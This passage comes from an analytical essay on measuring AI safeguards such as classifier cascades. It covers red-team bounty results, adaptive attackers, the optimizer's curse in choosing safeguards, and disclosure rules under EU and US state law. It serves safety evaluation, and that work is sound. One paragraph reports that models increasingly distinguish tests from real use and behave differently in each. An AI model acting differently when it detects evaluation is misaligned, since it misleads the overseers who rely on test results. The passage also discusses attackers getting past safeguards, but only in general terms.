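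The cascade also did worse when different people tested it. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme made 569,000 attempts and found no attack that worked on all eight questions, which would put a 95% upper limit on the success rate of about 5 per million. Outside experts then found some of these attacks, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The limit would have been valid for attackers like the bounty participants, but little help in predicting what experts could do.

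The reported rate of wrongly refused requests fell. Sharma and colleagues found that the first classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, with a standard error of at least 0.09 points. The later rates were 0.073% of production queries for the re-implementation and 0.050% for the latest system. The difference is too large to be sampling noise, but it may be due to the change from counting conversations to counting queries. If conversations averaged five queries and each refusal fell in a different conversation, 0.073% of queries would correspond to about 0.36% of conversations.

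A cleaner comparison is between the same system's refusal rates on test data and in use. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the last-generation system and the exchange classifier so that each would refuse 0.1% of requests in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. But on Anthropic's own traffic, the last-generation system refused 0.073% of requests, nearly twice the exchange classifier's 0.038%.

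Computing overhead fell the most. If the re-implementation used as much compute as the original, the overhead fell from 23.7% to about 0.8%, consistent with the roughly 1% that Anthropic has given. Much of the reduction came from redesigning the system, for example by reusing calculations that the guarded model already makes, so the first estimate wasn't necessarily wrong.

### Why scores fall after the first test

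Published defences often do much worse when stronger attackers test them, and the optimizer's curse explains only part of the drop. Suppose a team tests ten classifiers and picks the one that blocked the most attacks, 94%, although its true rate against attacks of that kind is 90%. After release, attackers learn how it works and the rate drops to 75%. The curse accounts for 4 of the 19 lost points, and the attackers' adaptation accounts for the other 15. A perfect correction for noise would still have predicted a rate of 90%.

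More data wouldn't help with the other 15 points. If the team had tested each classifier on 10,000 attacks, the standard error would have been only 0.3 points. With a true spread of 5 points, the shrinkage formula would then have kept more than 99% of the winner's lead, however much attackers later improved. The error from leaving out adaptation is a bias, because every repetition of the original test would leave it out too.

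Adaptation by attackers can look like the optimizer's curse because both make the chosen safeguard perform worse in use than in testing. Attackers have little reason to study safeguards that nobody uses, so adaptation mainly affects the chosen one. Repeating the original test with new attacks of the same kind would help to distinguish the two causes. The chosen safeguard's score should fall if selection on noise was the cause, but stay about the same if attackers adapted.

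Scores also depend on how many attempts an attacker gets. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. If attempts were independent, such a safeguard would block about 93% of individual attempts. Two developers with equally strong safeguards could therefore report 93% and 50% if one measured single attempts and the other measured sets of ten.

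*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares this to judging one medical treatment by survival after two years and another by survival after three. The paper sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. Both rates must estimate the same kind of quantity, for the same goals and the same limits on the attacker, and both tests must measure that quantity accurately. A confidence interval covers only sampling variation, so it doesn't show whether either condition holds.

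Anthropic's four tests only partly meet the first condition. Before testing the cascade, the company replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers the old questions with their marking schemes, and raised the rewards for attacks that worked on every question while cutting them for less general attacks. Seeing the marking schemes should make failures easier to find, but the lower rewards may discourage people from reporting less general attacks, so the net effect on the failure rate is unclear.

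Suppose these changes could shift a rate by a typical factor of 1.5 in either direction. Adding this to the noise raises the standard error for the production-grade system, which had one failure, only from a factor of 2.7 to 2.9, so noise is still the main problem. For the last-generation system, which had thirteen failures, the standard error rises from a factor of 1.3 to 1.6, so the test conditions matter more than noise.

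Tests can also miss faults in how a company installs a safeguard. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could let attacks through even when the classifier was sound. They also warn that developers who rely only on synthetic tests can overfit to them. Their own paper contains a mild example of overfitting, because they combined two classifiers using the weighting that gave the lowest attack success rate on the same test set they used to report the result. Equal weights did almost as well for the combination they favoured, so the overestimate is probably small.

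The guarded model itself may behave differently in tests than in real use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say that models now distinguish the two more often. If a model refuses more often when it recognises a test, a team that tests it with and without the safeguard will underestimate how much the safeguard adds, and a team that tests only the guarded model will underestimate the residual risk. Averaging over more requests doesn't correct either error.

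### How much safeguards really differ

The results from the four classifier systems give only an imprecise estimate of the true spread of protection. If all four had the same failure rate, chance alone would produce differences as large as those observed about one time in four. A rough 95% interval for the true spread runs from no difference to a factor of between 6 and 7. Both spreads in the table, 1.5 and 3, are well within it.

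The differences in computing are much clearer than the differences in protection. The exchange classifier uses 43 times as much computing as the production-grade system, and the typical spread across the four is a factor of about 5, little of which is noise. So if computing is a large part of the total cost, the production-grade system's lead in cost-effectiveness is more secure than its lead in protection.

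These figures cover one developer's successive designs of one kind of safeguard, and a company has little reason to publish versions it abandoned. They don't show how much classifiers from different companies differ, or how a classifier compares with user vetting, for which nobody counts failures per million attempts. A team also can't treat the difference between a developer's first test and a later, harder one as part of the true spread, because the attackers changed too.

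The true spread also depends on what a team wants to estimate. Suppose the most harm any safeguard could prevent is $60 million a year, and two safeguards let through 1% and 2% of it. Their residual risks are $0.6 million and $1.2 million, so the second is twice the first, but they prevent $59.4 million and $58.8 million of harm, a difference of only about 1%. If they cost the same, a team choosing by cost-effectiveness would lose little by picking the wrong one. A regulator that limits residual risk to $1 million a year would need far more precise tests, because only the first safeguard meets the limit.

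## How safety teams and regulators can choose and report

A safety team can make most of these corrections in a spreadsheet if it has a list of what it tested, a standard error for each score, and some attacks it hasn't used yet.

### From a list of candidates to a choice

The list should include every candidate that received a score, including repeat runs and variants that were later abandoned. The team should start it before testing, because people who reconstruct it afterwards are likely to forget failures. An automated search can log its own scores, so recording even thousands of entries takes almost no effort. The list can omit variants that the team dropped before scoring, since luck in testing played no part in rejecting them.

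Each standard error should cover differences between graders, red-teamers and sets of attacks, as well as variation between runs. Estimating all of this takes a lot of work and is worth doing only where a larger standard error would change the choice. In the invented example with six safeguards, a prior mean of 4 and a true spread of 2, B led with a posterior mean of 5.6, ahead of F (5.5) and D (5.0). If B's standard error were 2 instead of 1, its posterior mean would fall to 5.0 and F would lead. Doubling D's standard error would only put D further behind. The team should therefore check B's standard error first.

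Next, the team ranks the candidates by posterior mean under several priors. It should choose these priors before it sees the scores, because otherwise it can pick one that favours the safeguard it already likes. In this example, it could justify B, F or D that way. The six scores are about seven times as probable under a prior with a spread of 2, where B leads, as under one with a spread of 4, where D leads. This is evidence for B, but it isn't conclusive.

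This step takes an hour or so. A team can skip it if it tested similar safeguards with equal precision and has no reason to suspect occasional very large errors, because shrinkage then leaves the ranking unchanged, but it still has to correct any score it reports. If one safeguard ranks first under every plausible prior, the team can choose it without further testing. If the top safeguard depends on the prior, as it does here, another test may be worth running.

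### Which test to buy next

A further test helps the choice only if its result could change which safeguard the team picks. Let σ be the posterior standard deviation of a safeguard's true value, and let g be the gap between its posterior mean and that of its best rival. If the team could learn that safeguard's true value exactly, and nothing else, its choice would improve on average by

$$\sigma\left[\phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sigma}\right)-\frac{g}{\sigma}\left(1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sigma}\right)\right)\right]$$

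where φ and Φ are again the standard normal density and cumulative probability. For the current leader, g is its lead over the runner-up. A real test has a standard error e, and the same formula gives its value if σ²/√(σ² + e²) takes the place of σ. With a true spread of 2, the results in millions of dollars of prevented harm per $1 million spent are:

| Safeguard | Posterior mean | Perfect knowledge | Fresh test, standard error of 1 | Repeat of the original test |
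|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 5.5 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| D | 5.0 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| B | 5.6 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| A | 4.8 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| C | 4.0 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| E | 3.2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

F comes first because its expected value is only slightly below the highest, B's 5.6, and its true value is uncertain. There is a 47% chance that F is worth more than 5.6, and in those cases it is worth about 1.1 more on average. Multiplying the two gives 0.52. The team already knows B's value fairly well, so it has less to learn about B.

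D's high raw score came from the least precise test, so the team shouldn't adopt it yet. But D still has a 37% chance of being worth more than B's expected value. With a true spread of 4, learning D's true value would be worth about 1.1, compared with 0.66 for F, so the team should test D again rather than drop it.

But repeating D's original test would achieve little because it was so noisy. A fresh test with a standard error of 1 would need about 16 times as many attacks as D's first test, while F would need only four times as many as its own. If the original tests cost about the same, it is better to test F first. F's result then affects the value of testing D. If F scores 4 on a fresh test with a standard error of 1, its posterior mean falls to 4.5, B still has the highest posterior mean, and an equally precise test of D is still worth 0.37. If F scores 7, its posterior mean rises to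 6.5 and the test of D is worth only 0.14.

The more a team will spend on the safeguard, the more it can justify paying for a test. With a budget of $5 million, the precise test of F adds about $2.1 million of prevented harm on average. But if the money for testing comes out of the same budget, each dollar spent on testing means about $6 less prevented harm, so the team should pay at most about $340,000. With a budget of $200,000, the limit is about $14,000, and the team should probably choose B without testing.

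The benefit lost while waiting for a test can exceed the price of the test. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Suppose the scores are yearly rates and testing F takes three months, during which no safeguard is in place. The team gives up a quarter of B's yearly benefit, or 1.4, and testing gains it an average of 0.41 a year, so it needs more than three years of use to break even. If switching later is cheap, the team can install B immediately and test F and D in the meantime.

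These values include only the benefit of making better choices, and they hold only if the new test shares no bias with the old one, such as leaving out how attackers adapt.

### Reporting a fresh result

If the team runs fresh tests on B, D and F and picks the one with the best score, that score will also be too high on average, because the team used it to make the choice. To report an unbiased figure, the team has to hold back some attacks, use them only after it has made its final choice, and publish the result whatever it is.

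The team should report the result from the held-back attacks separately from the scores that led to the choice. Suppose the team chose B because it originally scored 6, and B then scores 5.2 on the held-back attacks, again with a standard error of 1. Combining the new result with the earlier posterior mean gives a best estimate of about 5.4. A reader who shares the team's prior can use 5.4, and one who doesn't can start from 5.2. If the team published only the average of the two raw scores, 5.6, neither reader could tell how much of it was due to selection.

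A final test isn't worth running if nobody will rely on the figure, for example when a team is choosing between two cheap filters that it can replace next month. It also adds little if the winner was far ahead in a precise test. Any result that the company will send to a regulator or use to justify relaxing another precaution needs the final test.

The team should also decide in advance what it will do if the winner's fresh score is poor. It can reasonably reject the winner and test the runner-up, but that is a further selection, so the report should then give both results.

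### When a small error doubles the residual risk

Suppose an AI system would cause $60 million of preventable harm a year without a safeguard. The developer says its chosen safeguard removes 90% of this harm, but it removes only 80%. The benefit is $48 million instead of $54 million, so the claim overstates it by an eighth. If the closest rival costs the same and removes 75%, the developer still chose correctly. But the residual risk is $12 million, twice the $6 million implied by the developer's claim. A regulator that relied on the claim and set a limit of $10 million would have approved a system that exceeds the limit.

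The same error of 10 percentage points matters more for residual risk when the claim is stronger:

| Claimed reduction | True reduction | Benefit overstated by | True residual risk, relative to the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 25% | 1.2 times |
| 90% | 80% | 12.5% | 2 times |
| 99% | 89% | 11% | 11 times |

An upper limit on the share of attacks that succeed is more useful to a regulator than the best estimate. If 10 of 100 fresh attacks get through, the estimate is 10%, but the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit is about 16%.

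The safety margin in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) could cover this problem. Developers who sign the code commit to applying a margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for the uncertainty in their assessments and the chance that people will get around their safeguards. The code gives the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as one example of uncertainty. If a developer's earlier fresh tests typically found twice the claimed residual risk, a margin of at least a factor of two would be a sensible start. The code doesn't say how large the margin should be, so a developer without such a record has to guess.

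### Dropping other safeguards

An inflated score for the winning safeguard can do the most damage when it leads a company to drop other safeguards. In the same example, the company also vets its users, which costs $4 million a year and removes half of whatever harm gets past the winning safeguard. If the company believes that only $6 million of harm gets past, vetting appears to prevent $3 million of harm for $4 million, so the company drops it. In fact $12 million gets past, so the company saves $4 million but suffers an extra $6 million of harm.

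The loss came from using the winning safeguard's score to decide whether to keep vetting. Without vetting, the residual risk is $12 million a year, compared with $6 million if the company had kept both. Choosing the winning safeguard was not a mistake, and even an accurate ranking wouldn't have prevented the loss.

The winning safeguard's score may also depend on the safeguards the company wants to drop. In Clymer and colleagues' method, for example, the evasion time includes time lost to bans. If a company stops banning accounts because its classifier scored well, it removes some of the evasion time that counted toward that score.

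A company should therefore keep its existing safeguards until a fresh test has measured the winner without them. Keeping vetting in the meantime would cost $4 million a year. Such an expense is hard to justify when the old safeguard would be too expensive even under a pessimistic estimate of how much harm the new one removes. If vetting cost $20 million a year, the company could drop it whether the winner removed 90% of the harm or only 80%.

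### Gross disproportion

British workplace safety law can require a measure even if it costs more than it is worth. An employer may leave out a practicable measure only if the money, time or trouble it takes would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, traces this rule to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case. The trade magazine SHP notes that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and that it predates the main statute on health and safety at work.

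The rule starts from a presumption in favour of the measure. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that the employer must show gross disproportion to avoid adopting it. (ALARP means "as low as reasonably practicable".) HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* puts the comparison as a formula. An employer can treat a measure as not worth doing if

$$\frac{\text{cost}}{\text{benefit}}>\text{disproportion factor}$$

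The factor starts at 1 and rises with the risk. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, guidance for hazardous sites such as chemical plants, subtracts the employer's own savings from the cost before the comparison. It also notes that HSE's guidelines don't define "gross".

An AI regulator could apply the same test to safeguards. Suppose it sets the factor at 3. In the last example, the developer's inflated claim makes vetting appear to cost 1.3 times its benefit. That is far below 3, so the developer has to keep vetting its users despite the error that misled it.

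It can't absorb every error. If vetting cost $12 million, the true ratio would be 12/6 = 2, and the regulator should require it. The inflated claim for the winning safeguard makes the ratio appear to be 12/3 = 4, so the developer is excused. Selection can add another error, because estimates for rejected options are too low on average. If a test shows vetting removing only 40% of the remaining harm when it really removes half, the apparent ratio rises to 5. The factor also rises with the risk, so a developer who understates the residual risk may face a lower factor.

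Selection can also lead a regulator to require too much. Suppose a regulator notices a new safeguard because it scored highest among many. It costs $12 million and has an estimated benefit of $6 million, so the ratio of cost to benefit is 2 and the presumption in its favour holds. If the true benefit is only $3 million, the ratio is 4, and every developer required to install it bears a grossly disproportionate cost.

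The gross disproportion factor offers limited protection when errors are large. If estimates of benefit are typically off by a factor of 3, the lowest-scoring of ten equally good safeguards is typically underestimated by a factor of about 5.4. A developer could then seem to prove that the cost of a safeguard is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, even though the safeguard is worth the cost.

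It seems better for a regulator to compare a measure's cost with the posterior mean of its benefit than to assume the highest plausible benefit for every rejected measure. Assuming the highest benefit would give developers a reason to test rejected measures properly, but it would also force them to buy measures that look worthwhile only because nobody has tested them well. When the cost and the posterior mean are close, the regulator should probably ask for a fresh test. Developers should run that test on the best rejected measure as well as on the one they prefer.

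### When a developer and a regulator both select

A developer may submit only its best result, and a regulator or government buyer may then choose among the submissions. Suppose five developers each test ten safeguards, all equally good and equally well tested. Each developer submits its highest score, and the regulator picks the highest of the five. That score is the highest of 50 estimates, so on average it is about 2.2 standard errors too high. If the regulator thinks only five safeguards were tested, it will subtract only about 1.2 standard errors.

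This also rewards developers for testing more safeguards. If one developer tests ten safeguards and another tests one, and all eleven are equally good, the first developer's best score will be the higher one ten times out of eleven.

In principle, a regulator with the right prior doesn't need to know how many candidates there were, as long as the developer tested each one only once. But the submissions are a poor source for that prior. Suppose that true scores average 4 with a spread of 2, and that each test has a standard error of 2. The five submitted scores will average about 8.4, and the best of them will average about 10.4, although that safeguard's true score will average only about 7.2. A regulator with all 50 results could estimate the prior from them and correct the best score.

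If the regulator had only the five submissions, their scores would typically differ by less than noise alone would produce. The regulator would conclude that the five safeguards are equally good and worth about 8.4 each, which overestimates the best submission by 1.2 and the average one by 2.2.

The number of attempts matters when a developer tests the same safeguard repeatedly or uses a pass-or-fail test. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed, a safeguard has to stop about 300 independent attacks without a failure. A safeguard that lets through exactly 1% of attacks has a 5% chance of passing this test. If a developer tests ten such safeguards, or one safeguard against ten different sets of attacks, the chance of at least one pass is 40%, but the certificate would look the same as if there had been only one attempt.

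The regulator can remove most of the selection bias introduced by developers by testing all five submissions itself on the same new attacks. It then faces only the ordinary optimizer's curse among five options, and it can score its final choice on attacks it has held back. This is expensive if red teams have to do the testing. It costs less to test only the leading submissions and require complete logs from every developer.

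### What developers have to disclose

Developers can sign the EU code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Before releasing one of the most capable models, a signatory gives the EU's AI Office a report with all the evaluation results relevant to the model's systemic risks (risks of large-scale harm). The report also explains how the developer ran and scored each evaluation and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. It describes every safeguard in use and its limitations, and compares the model's risk when safeguards are in place to its risk at full capability.

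That comparison is useful for estimating what the safeguards remove. Under the code, developers should also give outside evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards, so that the evaluators can check the difference.

However, the code doesn't explicitly require developers to list the safeguards they tried and dropped. A developer could argue that tests of a rejected classifier aren't relevant to the risks of the model it released. Signatories must keep a record of key risk management decisions and give it to the AI Office on request. The same applies to their reasons for choosing a particular state-of-the-art measure, if they rely on it to comply. The code lists repeated evaluation runs and measures of statistical significance as examples of good practice, but it doesn't require developers to report how many runs came before the reported one. The public may see only a summary.

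DLA Piper (2026) reported in July that Illinois had the only AI law in the United States requiring third-party audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the frontier AI laws in California and New York don't require them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When they release a model, these developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The disclosure provisions don't require developers to report rejected safeguards, the number of test runs or standard errors.

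From 2028, an independent auditor must check each year whether the developer complies with these duties and assess its internal controls. The auditor doesn't have to repeat any safeguard tests, but the law requires developers to follow the safety framework they publish. If a developer commits in its framework to keeping a complete log of candidate safeguards and running a final test on unused attacks, the auditor must check whether it did so and has a legal right to the materials needed. A developer could therefore make its selection process auditable without any change in the law.

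The Illinois act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Publishing the best of ten test runs as if it were the only one might count as misleading, but the ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances. A team that didn't know about the optimizer's curse could probably rely on that exemption.

California signed two further laws on 9 September 2026. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit. Organisations that want the state's designation must describe the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, and the state has until the start of 2028 to write the criteria. The state could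 use these criteria to favour auditors who ask for complete test logs. DLA Piper describes a federal discussion draft that would require large developers to hire licensed auditors, while Virginia is only studying the idea.

A disclosure rule aimed at the optimizer's curse could be short. For each safeguard that a developer relies on, the developer would report how many candidates were scored, how many times it ran each test, the standard errors, and whether the reported result came from held-out attacks, meaning attacks not used to choose the safeguard. Developers may have good reason to keep the details of failed safeguards secret, since attackers could learn from them. Developers could give the full log to the auditor or regulator and publish only the counts and the held-out result.
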